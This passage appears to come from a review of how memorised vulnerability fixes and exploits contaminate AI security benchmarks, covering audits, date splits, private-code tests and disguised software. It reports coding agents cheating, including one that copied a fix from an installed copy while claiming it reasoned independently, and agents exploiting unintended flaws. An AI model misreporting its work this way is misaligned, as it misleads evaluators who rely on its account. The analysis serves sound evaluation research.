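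One of the clearest cases of recall comes from a task on Plone, a system for managing websites. The fix controls which file types a browser may display and which it must download, since some files can carry an attack. The model reproduced the official fix's imports, its lists of allowed and forbidden types, and its comments, including the phrase "which must always be downloaded, for security reasons". None of this was in the task description. In other cases, models copied comments hundreds of characters long.

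A task from Mako, another template tool, shows why a reviewer should not rely on the agent's own account. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code found an installed copy of Mako that already contained the fix in a folder used for testing. The agent printed the source code of the function it needed and then wrote that the copy confirmed "the implementation I'd reasoned out independently". But the transcript contained no earlier draft or idea. The agent then submitted the code character for character, including a comment that cited an issue number. A reviewer who saw only the patch could easily have mistaken the copying for recall.

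#### What happened to the scores

The audit changed the scores of the four newest entries as follows:

| Agent program and model | Functional score | Security score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% → 73.7% | 23.5% → 14.5% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.9% → 75.4% | 24.7% → 20.7% |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 78.3% → 75.4% | 16.3% → 14.0% |
| Cursor, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.5% → 79.3% | 16.9% → 17.9% |

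The nine-point fall in the first row does not measure recall alone, because Compagna also corrected the grading of the security tests. The old method allowed a certain number of failed tests, since some tests in these projects fail for unrelated reasons. In a task from the image library Pillow, two tests failed and the limit was three, so the solution passed as secure even though one of the failed tests checked for the vulnerability. The new method uses the results of the relevant security tests.

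The correction also raised some scores. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex gained 4.5 points on security, even though Compagna had confirmed that it cheated in two cases. Better grading can therefore change a score by several points. Compagna attributes most of the changes across the ranking to cheating that the earlier audit had missed, but does not give the share of each model's change that came from cheating.

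The set of scored tasks also seems to have changed. All eight earlier percentages in the table are consistent with a total of 166 tasks, while the later ones are consistent with 179. Subtracting the earlier percentages from the later ones therefore compares results on slightly different sets of tasks.

The corrected scores also count every remembered solution as a failure, as in the April audit. An agent that passes the functional tests on three quarters of the tasks would probably have passed many of the remembered ones without remembering the solution, so its corrected functional score is too low. This affects security scores less, because agents rarely pass the security tests on their own.

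#### How far to trust the classifications

Endor Labs sells security products for AI coding agents, so it benefits commercially from evidence that such agents write insecure code. Each case of recall it confirms can only lower an agent's security score. It has also announced joint work with Cursor, whose agent program it ranks. The Plone and NumPy matches are striking regardless, but these interests are a reason to have outsiders check the less obvious cases.

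The audit reports describe no such check. Zhao and colleagues independently saw agents using project history, which supports the findings on run-time leakage but is little evidence about the 137 cases of recall. Compagna also gives no error rate for the language model that makes the final decision. Full transcripts would let others repeat the work. NIST points out that the SWE-bench project publishes logs of submissions to its ranking, which let outsiders measure the effect of a similar history loophole after it was discovered.

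In later results, the count varied considerably with the agent program and the model. Compagna confirmed 38 cases for Fable 5 in Claude Code, 33 of them recall. Endor Labs found 29 for the same model in Cursor, 28 of them recall. In September, Compagna (2026) reported 17 for its successor, Fable 5.1, mostly partial recall. The security score rose from 19.6% to 37.4% at the same time, so an increase in detected recall cannot explain the higher score.

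### Published exploits

Recall of exploits is harder to study because exploits contain fewer copied comments. One piece of direct evidence comes from Anthropic's account of its own model, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic asked the model to exploit a set of known Linux kernel vulnerabilities. In a few cases, including CVE-2024-1086, the model referred to exploit walkthroughs that other people had published. The paper gives these cases as an example of why it is hard to tell new ability from memory in tests on known flaws.

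The note omits how many such cases there were and whether the model needed the walkthroughs to succeed. It is still credible evidence that recall occurs, since Anthropic had no obvious interest in making its model look less capable.

The same article presents two other kernel exploits in detail as evidence of skill. The team gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known kernel vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025. The model selected 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to gain full control of the machine succeeded. Carlini and colleagues concede that the model may have known about these flaws, but they doubt that this explains the exploits, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for unpublished flaws. This is a good argument that the model could have written the two exploits without relying on memory, but it does not show whether the model did so, or how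 many of the other successes involved memory.

### ExploitGym's judge

ExploitGym has a rule against copying public exploits. Its tasks include 520 on ordinary programs, 185 on the V8 JavaScript engine and 193 on the Linux kernel. The agent receives a proof of concept, the source code, a description of the flaw and the compiled program, but by default not the patch.

An attempt must pass two checks. First, the agent must submit a flag that it can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. The system generates each flag afresh, so a model cannot have memorised it, as it could with a flag from an old contest. Second, an AI agent acting as judge reads the full transcript and the exploit. It must reject the attempt if the agent being tested attacked a different vulnerability or reproduced a known public exploit.

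Without the second check, a benchmark can give credit for an attack that doesn't use the intended flaw. In CAISI's version of the web CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that would send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending the server random data until it stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success.

On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but the judges counted only 120 as successes. Wang and colleagues, who made ExploitGym, attribute the gap to agents exploiting vulnerabilities other than the intended one. In the transcripts they read, the agent had usually noticed a more useful flaw near the intended one. Less often, it decided that the intended flaw was not exploitable and searched the program for another. They note that agents may also already know of flaws in old versions of the software, so some of these cases could involve recall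 too.

The paper does not report how often the judges rejected an attempt for reproducing a public exploit. To test the judges, two authors read 58 transcripts and recorded whether each exploit triggered the intended vulnerability. GPT-5.5's answers matched theirs in all 58 cases and Claude Opus 4.6's in 56. But an exploit copied from a write-up about the intended vulnerability also triggers it, so these results do not show that the judges can recognise copying. Even a capable judge would have to recall or find the public exploit to recognise a copy.

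Wang and colleagues do not analyse contamination separately. They argue that the risk is smaller because complete exploits for most of the tasks are not widely available. That is reasonable for bugs found by automated tools, which usually come with only a crashing input, but not for the kernel tasks from Google's kernelCTF programme, which come with full exploits and detailed write-ups. Wang and colleagues reduced each of these exploits to a PoC for the task, but a model may have read the original. The other kernel tasks come from syzbot, an automated bug finder, and have no such write-ups. The paper gives only a combined kernel score. Separate scores for the two groups could help show whether the published exploits made a difference, though the kernelCTF flaws may also be easier because somebody has already shown that they are exploitable.

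At least one of the successes is hard to attribute to recall. GPT-5.4 exploited a V8 flaw that an automated tool had reported in October 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. The proof of concept was five lines long and caused only a harmless error in the normal version of the program. The agent worked out why, turned the error into a way to read memory and eventually ran its own code. The researchers had switched off several of the browser's usual defences for the test, and the exploit failed when they turned them back on.

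### False alarms and missed recall

An audit can mistake a fix that a model worked out itself for one it remembered, because security fixes are often short and a vulnerability may have one obvious remedy. For example, Fable 5 solved a task based on a vulnerability in jwcrypto, an encryption library, that let a small compressed message expand until it used up the machine's memory. The official fix rejects messages above a certain compressed size, and so does Fable 5's.

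Compagna suspected that the model had remembered the fix but leaned towards accepting the solution as genuine, because the model had formatted its code differently and had justified its choice of limit by citing a similar limit elsewhere in the project and how compression works. Compagna reached the same conclusion, for similar reasons, about the model's patch for a task from lxml, a library for processing web pages, though that patch was also close to the official one. Neither case is certain, because a model could remember the idea of a fix and then give sound reasons for it.

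Short matches are therefore weak evidence that the model remembered a fix, and any count that relies on them will include some solutions the model worked out itself. Long copied comments and unexplained CVE numbers are much stronger evidence. But even they prove only that the model remembered the fix, and it might have solved the task without doing so.

The opposite error, missing a remembered fix, is probably more common. A model that remembers which function is flawed, or the general idea of the repair, can write its own code, leaving a reviewer no text to match to the published patch. Chen and colleagues found many such partial memories when they tested for recall directly. An agent that starts from one looks as if it guessed well. Recall is even harder to spot in PoCs and exploits, because a binary input has no comments and a model may have to adapt a remembered attack to a new target.

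Compagna's *Best in Class, Novel in Method* lists a borderline pattern, "recall-then-diverge", among the 38 cases confirmed for Claude Opus 5. The name suggests that the model starts with a remembered fix and then departs from it. The further it departs, the less a comparison with the official patch can reveal.

The agent's written reasoning could provide some of the missing evidence, as it did when Mythos Preview mentioned the walkthroughs. But if a model recalls a fix without mentioning it, a reviewer has only the patch and the list of commands to examine.

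A clean audit is therefore hard to interpret. When Compagna (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, the automated checks flagged 16 solutions and the inspection cleared all of them. Astra's security score was 34.1%, among the highest in the ranking. It may have worked out all its answers from the code, or it may have remembered some of the fixes and written them in its own way.

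## Comparing scores before and after a model's knowledge cutoff

An audit can miss a remembered fix if the agent writes it in its own way. Splitting scores by disclosure date avoids this problem because it requires only the scores and dates. If published records helped a model, the model should solve a larger share of the vulnerabilities disclosed before its knowledge cutoff than of those disclosed after.

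### GPT-4 and 15 one-day vulnerabilities

An early study, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), instead compared how well agents exploited 15 real one-day vulnerabilities with and without the CVE description in the prompt. With the description, GPT-4 exploited 13 (87%). GPT-3.5, several open models and two standard security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited none. Without the description, GPT-4 exploited one (7%).

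The sharp drop in GPT-4's score without the CVE descriptions could mean that it remembered little about the vulnerabilities, or that it had read about them in training but didn't connect them with the websites it was attacking. The 87% score with the descriptions is also ambiguous, because GPT-4 could have worked out the attacks from the descriptions or used them to recall published exploits.

Removing the vulnerability description from the prompt takes away the cue for recall but also makes the task harder. A date split leaves the prompt unchanged and is intended to vary only what the model could have read in training.

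### What a date split assumes

A date split assumes that vulnerabilities from before and after the cutoff are equally difficult. If the later ones are harder, the score will drop even if the model memorized nothing. If they are easier, the model may score just as well without memorized material, which will hide the effect of contamination. There is no general reason to expect equal difficulty, since projects fix their simplest bugs and rewrite old code, and people change how they describe vulnerabilities.

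This comparison assumes that the cutoff is correct, which is false if later training on CVE tasks added newer vulnerabilities. Training data also tends to contain little about vulnerabilities disclosed just before the cutoff. A vulnerability disclosed a week before the cutoff counts as exposed, even though hardly anyone had written about it by the cutoff date.

Disclosure dates cause a similar problem, because the training data may already contain the patch for a vulnerability disclosed after the cutoff. Evaluators can reduce this problem by sorting vulnerabilities by patch date and excluding those patched within a few months of the cutoff.

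Errors in the dates mostly shrink the gap in scores by making the two groups more alike. A clear drop after the cutoff is therefore stronger evidence of contamination than the lack of a drop is evidence against it, if the two groups are equally difficult. Even with perfect dates, the comparison would miss the benefit of familiarity with a project, because it helps with bugs from both periods.

### CyberGym's date split

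Wang and colleagues, who made CyberGym, compared four models' scores on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. They used level 1, the benchmark's standard test. For each model, more than 50 of the vulnerabilities were disclosed after the cutoff.

| Model | Solved before cutoff | Solved after cutoff | Fisher's exact test, *p* | Z-test, *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
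| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the model were equally good at both groups. Researchers usually call a gap significant when *p* is below 0.05, and all of these are at least 0.1. Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination has limited impact on CyberGym.

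They also checked whether the two groups were equally difficult, using the length of the reference PoC as a rough measure. Length is a sensible choice because agents solved only around 10% of the tasks with PoCs longer than 100 bytes and did much better on very short ones. The length distributions before and after each cutoff looked very similar.

But a task can also be hard for reasons that PoC length does not capture, such as an unfamiliar project or a vague description. The two groups also come from different collections. The ARVO cases end in July 2024, and the team collected the 139 newer ones. For GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, the later group of 142 must therefore consist of those 139 cases and three from ARVO. Any difference between the two collections would show up as a difference between the periods.

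Wang and colleagues offer the low scores as further evidence against contamination. Low scores do show that the models could not recall answers to most of the tasks, but they show much less about the tasks a model did solve, which are the ones where recall would matter.

### What 142 later vulnerabilities can rule out

A gap that is not significant can still be large. The counts for GPT-4.1 give a range of plausible values:

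- gap = 133/1,365 − 8/142 = 9.7% − 5.6% = 4.1 points
- standard error = √(0.097 × 0.903 / 1,365 + 0.056 × 0.944 / 142) = 2.1 points
- 95% interval = 4.1 ± 1.96 × 2.1, or roughly 0 to 8 points

This formula is crude when there are only eight successes in one group. Newcombe's method, which handles small counts better, gives an interval of about −1 to 7 points. By either method, the data are consistent both with no effect and with an effect that accounts for most of GPT-4.1's score before the cutoff.

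GPT-4.1 solved 1.7 times as large a share of the earlier vulnerabilities as of the later ones, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 3.5. Its true success rate on the earlier group may therefore be slightly lower than on the later group, or more than three times as high.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small later group. If contamination really had doubled GPT-4.1's score, from 4.9% to 9.7%, the Z-test with 142 later vulnerabilities would have found a significant gap slightly less than half the time. Wang and colleagues would have needed between 400 and 500 later vulnerabilities for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap as large as the one in the table.

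Results for the other models only slightly narrow the range of possible effects. The simple calculation gives intervals of −7.7 to 6.5 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, −5.4 to 5.0 for GPT-5 and −3.2 to 2.4 for o4-mini, where a positive number means a better score before the cutoff. A benefit of 5 points, which would look small on a test where models score 80%, would be almost two thirds of GPT-5's score here.

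The comparisons are not good evidence that exposure raised scores either. If there were no real effect, at least one of four independent comparisons would still give *p* ≤ 0.11 more than a third of the time, so GPT-4.1's drop may be luck. If the drop is real and the model was exposed to every earlier vulnerability, exposure turned about 4% of failures into successes (*r* = 0.04 in the inflation formula), and the upper end of the interval is 9%. Deliberate training on the answers produced values from 4% to 14% in Singh's experiment, so CyberGym's split cannot exclude effects of that size.

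Results from level 0, where the agent receives no description, suggest little recall. Remembering a vulnerability should help more at this level because the prompt does not name the function or the cause. GPT-4.1 reproduced 5 of the 142 later vulnerabilities, or 3.5%, the same as its rate on the whole benchmark. But with only five successes, the true rate for later vulnerabilities could be from about 1.5% to 8%.

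#### Newer models

All four models date from 2025 and failed more than 85% of the tasks. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. With high reasoning, its score on a random subset of 300 tasks rose from 7.7% to 22.0%, but the comparison by date does not include the high-reasoning runs. More reasoning could reduce the effect of contamination by letting the model solve tasks without recalling the patch, or increase it by helping the model build on a patch it partly remembers.

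Repeating the test on recent models, including those from 2026, requires newer tasks. CyberGym's newest vulnerability became public on 21 April 2025, so a model with a later cutoff has no unexposed group. The split omits Claude Sonnet 4, which had the best score with thinking switched off (17.9%). Its training data runs to March 2025, which leaves at most a few weeks of vulnerabilities after its cutoff.

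Higher scores would make some effects easier to detect. For a model that solves about half the tasks, a test on 142 later vulnerabilities would give an interval of roughly 9 points on either side of the score. That interval is wider in points than GPT-4.1's but much narrower relative to the score.

### Models that judged urgency better after the cutoff

In a study presented in February 2026, models did slightly better on vulnerabilities that they could not have read about. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, in *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, tested whether models can help security teams decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. The models did not find or exploit anything. For each vulnerability, they answered four questions from a framework used by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA):

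- Is anyone exploiting it, or is there at least a public PoC?
- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- How much control or damage would it allow?
- How badly would it affect the organisation's mission and people's wellbeing?

The sample contained 384 vulnerabilities, half from before 1 August 2023 and half from after 1 November 2023. The stated cutoffs of all three models tested (Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash) fall between these dates. Al Haddad and colleagues tested each vulnerability on every model with 12 prompt styles and three imaginary organisations, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 124,416 queries.

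They scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's uses of a label that are correct with the share of cases deserving that label that it finds. The mean was 0.393 before the cutoff and 0.437 after it. The evidence for a real improvement is weak, because the 95% interval for the difference includes zero (−0.0045 to 0.0928, *p* = 0.075).

Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that outdated records in the training data lower the models' scores. Early reports on a vulnerability can be incomplete, and people later publish exploits, correct the list of affected versions and change the severity rating. A model trained on several conflicting accounts may use the wrong one. For a newer vulnerability, it has only the prompt, which in this study included the CVE description and, where available, material such as advisories and patch code.

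#### Can old knowledge mislead a model?

This explanation is plausible, and some separate evidence supports part of it. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, had two security experts read models' explanations of 64 pairs of functions from a public dataset, each pair made up of a vulnerable function and its patched version. Claude Sonnet 5 appealed to outside knowledge, such as a known CVE or fix, in 44% of its answers, while GPT-5.5 did so in only 2%. The experts judged 61% of Claude Sonnet 5's claims about outside knowledge wrong.

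In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 cited CVE-2019-6974 when examining a Linux kernel function and called both the vulnerable and patched versions vulnerable. Recalling that a function once had a flaw is not enough to determine whether a given version still has it. Exposure to published vulnerability records can therefore lower a score when the test includes patched code. CyberGym's reproduction task does not ask the model to judge patched code.

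#### Rival explanations for the better scores

But the urgency study cannot show that outdated records caused the difference. The correct answer to its fourth question depended on an organisation the researchers had invented, so no CVE record could contain it. Gemini 1.5 Flash still did worse on this question for vulnerabilities from after the cutoff, with all 12 styles of prompt. Something other than remembered facts must have differed between the two groups, such as the kinds of vulnerability or the amount of text in the prompts.

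Errors in the answer key could also produce the pattern. Al Haddad and colleagues took most of the correct answers from CISA's annotated records. Those records list no exploitation for CVE-2019-2861, although a public exploit database contains at least a proof-of-concept exploit for it. A model that had learned about this exploit in training would have its correct answer marked wrong. Such errors may be more common for older vulnerabilities, because people have had more time to publish exploits that the key leaves out.

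The statistical test wrongly treats the 144 averages on each side of the cutoff, one for every combination of model, prompt style and question, as independent. They all come from the same 192 vulnerabilities and the same three models. An unusual set of vulnerabilities would shift many of the averages together, and the interval does not account for that.

Earlier studies have produced conflicting results, as Al Haddad and colleagues acknowledge. Roberts and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coding problems from after their cutoffs. Rahman and colleagues found negligible improvements after the cutoff when GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS wrote code. Cao and colleagues also found that some models improved after the cutoff, and suggested that recent code is easier to predict because language models wrote much of it. If so, models' advantage on newer code could hide the effect of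 contamination when scores are split by date.

### Splits in three other kinds of test

#### Detecting vulnerable Java methods

*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) tests whether a model can tell if a Java method is vulnerable. It contains 30,637 methods drawn from the records of 1,740 CVEs. For each model, Szolnoki and Antal split 12,139 test-set methods, all linked to CVEs published from July 2023 onwards, by whether the CVE was published before or after the model's knowledge cutoff.

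| Model | Cutoff | Methods before cutoff | Methods after cutoff | F1, all methods | F1, after cutoff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 1,516 | 10,623 | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | June 2024 | 3,880 | 8,259 | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | July 2024 | 5,299 | 6,840 | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 7,194 | 4,945 | 0.444 | 0.480 |

Szolnoki and Antal write that all four of these models do better on the later methods, but their figures show DeepSeek-V3 doing slightly worse. They suggest that the earlier CVEs are harder, which may be true. But the comparison assumes that the earlier and later CVEs are equally hard, and without that assumption the scores are weak evidence for or against memorization.

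The F1 scores also come from a sample of 200 methods rather than the thousands counted in the middle columns. If the sample has the same proportions as the full set, only about 80 of its methods come from after Claude Sonnet 4's cutoff, and perhaps 14 of those are vulnerable. If the model found one more of these vulnerable methods, its F1 would rise by about as much as the reported gain. The score for all methods also includes the later ones, so the table does not directly compare methods from before and after the cutoff.

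Szolnoki and Antal also trained several small models themselves, so they knew exactly which labelled examples those models had been trained on. One, UniXcoder, reached an F1 of 0.446 when they split the methods at random, which allowed methods from the same project, including near-copies, to appear in both the training and the test data. Its F1 fell to 0.298 on projects absent from the training examples, and to 0.171 when it was trained on CVEs from before 2023 and tested on those from July 2023 onwards. Near-copies and familiar projects can therefore raise a score substantially. A date split on a large model leaves much of that advantage in place, because the same projects appear on both sides of the cutoff.

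#### Penetration testing

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) divided this work into stages and wrote 346 tasks across 12 vulnerable systems. They tested nine models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7, and found that the models had no consistent advantage on tasks involving vulnerabilities from before the cutoff.

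This is mildly reassuring, but recall can help only a little on these tasks. When a task requires information about a vulnerability, the prompt supplies it. In the stage where models gather possible weaknesses, they plan web searches, which can find CVE records published after the cutoff as easily as older ones. The 346 tasks are also grouped by system into 12 clusters, so they provide less information than 346 unrelated vulnerabilities would.

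The failures show that a record can be of little help even when the model can read it. An attack on CVE-2023-25826 needed 12 parameters, and GPT-4o's version included only four. Yang and colleagues found that nearly half of the failed attacks were missing parameters, and that in about a third the model had changed or dropped special characters the attack needed. A model that gets such details wrong while reading them is unlikely to reproduce them reliably from training.

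#### Explaining a vulnerability

The audit by Hu and colleagues compares how often newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, made reasoning errors on vulnerabilities collected before and after the training date. Its main dataset contains 851 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, including 269 new pairs that the researchers collected to guard against contamination. They report no significant difference between the two periods, but give no rates or intervals.

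The new pairs are unevenly spread across flaw types, making up 100 of the 200 pairs for memory leaks but only 4 of the 80 for unreleased resources. An overall comparison of old and new pairs could therefore confuse the effect of the period with the effect of the flaw type. A collection date is also less informative than a publication date, because researchers can collect a CVE long after it was published.

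Reasoning errors are a poor measure of recall. Hu and colleagues found such errors about as often when the verdict was correct as when it was wrong. A model that remembers that a function is vulnerable could give the right verdict and then invent a faulty explanation. Contamination might then raise the number of correct verdicts without changing the error rate in the explanations.

### Separating difficulty from exposure

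If a model scores lower on vulnerabilities disclosed after its knowledge cutoff, those tasks may be harder, or the model may do worse because it had not read about them in training. One model's scores cannot distinguish these explanations, because both apply to the same tasks. Comparing two models with different cutoffs can help. Both can be tested on the same vulnerabilities disclosed between the two cutoffs, so the difference in their scores does not come from one set of tasks being harder, but only the model with the later cutoff could have read about those vulnerabilities in training.

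The invented scores below are for two hypothetical models attempting the same tasks. Model A has a January knowledge cutoff, and model B, which is stronger, has a July cutoff.

| Vulnerabilities disclosed | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January (both exposed) | 44% | 54% | 10 points |
| January to July (only B exposed) | 30% | 46% | 16 points |
| After July (neither exposed) | 24% | 34% | 10 points |

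Model B leads Model A by 10 points when both models or neither had exposure, and by 16 points when only B did. The extra 6 points are the estimated effect of exposure. A's score falls by 14 points from the first row to the second, and the remaining 8 points of that fall come from the greater difficulty of the tasks. Someone using a simple date split might attribute all 14 points to contamination.

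The calculation assumes that B's advantage in skill would otherwise be the same in every period. This could be false if B is especially good at hard tasks and one period contains more of them. The first and last rows provide a partial check, since B's lead should be about equal in both. The calculation also assumes that exposure has a similar effect on both models where both have it. These assumptions would be more plausible for two models from the same developer that are close in skill but have different cutoffs.

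CyberGym has too few tasks for this comparison. The counts in its date split imply that only 54 vulnerabilities fall between the cutoffs of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A 10% success rate would mean about five solved tasks, not enough to detect a difference of a few percentage points. The urgency study left out the three months between its models' cutoffs. Each of its two groups therefore fell entirely before or entirely after every model's cutoff, but this removed the vulnerabilities that only some of the models could have seen.

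JavaVulBench is better suited to this comparison because it has 5,678 methods between the cutoffs of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Szolnoki and Antal used a sample of 200 methods to limit the cost, and it would include fewer than 100 of these. Running both models on the full test set would provide far more data, though the number of independent cases is smaller than the number of methods because several methods can belong to one CVE.

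## Testing models on private code and on disguised public code

A date split depends on an accurate cutoff, and familiar projects still appear both before and after it. Two other comparisons need no cutoff. One tests models on code that its owner never published, so neither the code nor any public account of its flaws can be in the training data. The other changes how a program with a published vulnerability looks but not what it does, so that a model is less likely to connect it with anything in its training data.

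### Vulnerabilities from a private product

*Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, 2025) compared five models on open-source and private code. The open-source cases came from CWE-Bench-Java, a set of 120 Java projects that each contain one vulnerability with a CVE record. The researchers left out 20 projects for technical reasons, such as files too long for the models. The 35 private cases came from Teamscale, a commercial tool for monitoring code quality. Its maker, CQSE, employs two of the study's five authors. Teamscale has more than 1.7 million lines of code, and CQSE records its security bugs only in an internal system.

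For each case, the researchers gave the model a pre-fix version of every file that the fix changed. The model had to list the vulnerabilities it saw and name the methods (Java's term for functions) involved. It got credit for finding the vulnerability if it named at least one method that the fix changed. Any reported vulnerability that included none of those methods counted as a false alarm.

Precision is the share of a model's reports that are correct. The formula for F1 combines it with the share of vulnerabilities found:

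F1 = 2 × precision × share found / (precision + share found)

A model that reports everything finds many vulnerabilities but has low precision, which keeps its F1 low. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the open-source cases and the second for Teamscale.

| Model | Precision | Share of vulnerabilities found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.46 → 0.22 | 0.75 → 0.40 | 0.57 → 0.28 |
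| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.74 → 0.57 | 0.51 → 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 → 0.45 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.71 → 0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.65 → 0.43 | 0.42 → 0.26 | 0.51 → 0.32 |
| o3-mini | 0.62 → 0.36 | 0.68 → 0.46 | 0.65 → 0.40 |

Average precision fell from 56% to 34%, and average F1 fell by about 20 points. The fall in precision was statistically significant for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had no significant change on any measure. Gemini's F1 still fell by 19 points, so its changes may have been non-significant more because there were few private cases than because the model was unaffected.

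Dozono and colleagues also sorted the flaws into two types. Access control flaws let someone reach things they should not, and injection flaws let an attacker's input run as code or commands. F1 fell by an average of 27 points on access control and 16 on injection. GPT-4o lost 35 points on access control but gained slightly on injection, from 0.63 to 0.67. The 0.67 comes from 10 Teamscale cases, and GPT-4o found seven of them. If it had missed one more, its F1 would have been about 0.60, below its open-source score.

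### Other explanations for the drop

All the private cases come from one product, Teamscale, which may simply be harder to analyse than the average open-source project. Private code is not always harder for models. Ahmed and colleagues tested models on completing and summarising code and found a significant drop in performance on private C++ code but none on private C# code.

The two sets also contain different mixtures of flaws. Access control makes up 25 of the 35 Teamscale cases but only 46 of the 100 open-source ones. This should have helped the models on Teamscale, because all five had a higher F1 on access control than on injection in the open-source set. But the access control label may cover different flaws in each set. All 46 open-source cases are path traversal flaws, in which an attacker uses a file name containing ".." to get out of the permitted folder. These flaws look similar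 and have a standard fix. CQSE does not classify its bugs as finely, and the Teamscale group could include missing permission checks, which a model can spot only by working out what each user should be allowed to do.

The scoring rule is lenient because one correct method is enough. It may have been more lenient on one set than on the other, since a case is easier if the fix changed many methods or the files contain few methods. The paper reports neither count. Longer files would also give a model more opportunities for false alarms. GPT-4o's figures imply about 0.4 false alarms per open-source case and 0.7 per Teamscale case.

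The researchers ran 15 significance tests, three for each model, and mention no correction for the number of tests. Under a strict correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 15, four results remain significant: all three for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the fall in precision for o3-mini. Every model did worse on every measure, but all five faced the same 35 cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The study is good evidence that the open-source scores overstate what these models could do on Teamscale, but much weaker evidence that contamination is the reason.

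### Code that was public before anyone reported the flaw

Dozono and colleagues also compared 81 open-source cases whose CVE records date from before 2023 with 19 from 2023 or later. All five models had a lower F1 on the later cases, but only GPT-4o and o3-mini did significantly worse on any measure. GPT-4o found 80% of the earlier vulnerabilities and 58% of the later ones. o3-mini found 73% of the earlier ones and 47% of the later ones, and its F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.44. None of these differences would remain significant under the strict correction.

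The dividing line also matches the models' knowledge cutoffs poorly. These run from October 2023, for GPT-4o and o3-mini, to October 2024, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and only one of the 19 later cases has a CVE record from 2024. The models could therefore have read about many of the supposedly unseen flaws. The two models whose scores fell significantly have the earliest cutoffs, as one would expect if contamination were the cause. But Gemini 1.5 Pro's cutoff is only a month later, and its F1 fell by just five points.

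Better dates would not solve another problem that Dozono and colleagues point out. Vulnerable code can be in a model's training data long before anyone reports the flaw. Log4j's dangerous feature, for example, was public for about eight years before the flaw was disclosed. A model may find a flaw more easily in code it has seen before, even if it has never seen the CVE record. The researchers could not measure this effect, because CWE-Bench-Java does not record when each flaw entered the code.

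A model trained on old code with an unreported flaw becomes familiar with the project but isn't shown the flaw, because nothing in the code marks it. Testing on private code removes both this familiarity and the published answer, while a date split removes only the answer. That may be one reason why the average F1 gap was about 20 points between open-source code and Teamscale but only 13 in the date split.

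### Hiding the name of the software

Researchers can avoid comparing different flaws by testing models on the same ones twice, with the code disguised and undisguised. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Discovery or Memorization?* with AnonVul, a benchmark of 132 business-logic vulnerabilities disclosed between January 2025 and March 2026. A business-logic flaw breaks a rule specific to one application. In the log-management program Graylog, for instance, users were meant to create access tokens only for their own accounts, but an ordinary user could create one with an administrator's powers.

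To disguise Graylog, the team renamed it "operations-console", changed the web address for creating tokens and altered 13 other identifying details. They kept the roles, permissions and workflows, which an agent needs to find the flaw. They then reran a known attack to check that it still worked on the disguised program and failed on the patched version.

Six agents attempted 20 of the flaws in both forms. Each agent tried each flaw once with only the running application and once with the source code as well, which makes 240 attempts per form. The agents succeeded in 51 attempts (21.25%) when the software was disguised and in 98 (40.83%) when they could see its name and version. Ten of the 47 extra successes came from one program, Copyparty, where the agents succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts with the disguise and in all 12 without it.

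The disguise is unlikely to have caused this gap by making the code harder to read, because it preserves what the agent needs to understand the application, and half the attempts involved no source code. One possible explanation is that the agent remembered the flaw. In 24.2% of the attempts with the name visible, the agent referred to knowledge of past or likely vulnerabilities in the product. Such references do not always show that the agent remembers a real vulnerability. On Graylog, Claude Sonnet 4.6 claimed to be considering known vulnerabilities but wrote the placeholder "CVE-2024-XXXX" and guessed that there might be ways around the authorisation checks. The name could also mislead the agent. On Gitea, a program for hosting code, Kimi K2.6 pursued unrelated old vulnerabilities and missed the one it was being tested on.

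An agent given a program's name can also use what it recalls about the program's normal pages, settings and interfaces. If all 20 flaws count as exposed, the gain corresponds to *r* = 0.25 in the inflation formula, well above the 0.04 to 0.14 that Singh measured. But the 0.25 figure includes the benefit of this familiarity, so the value for recall of the flaw alone should be lower. The estimate is also rough, because Yang and colleagues ran each attempt only once and chose the 20 flaws to include both earlier successes and earlier failures.

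### Rewriting the code

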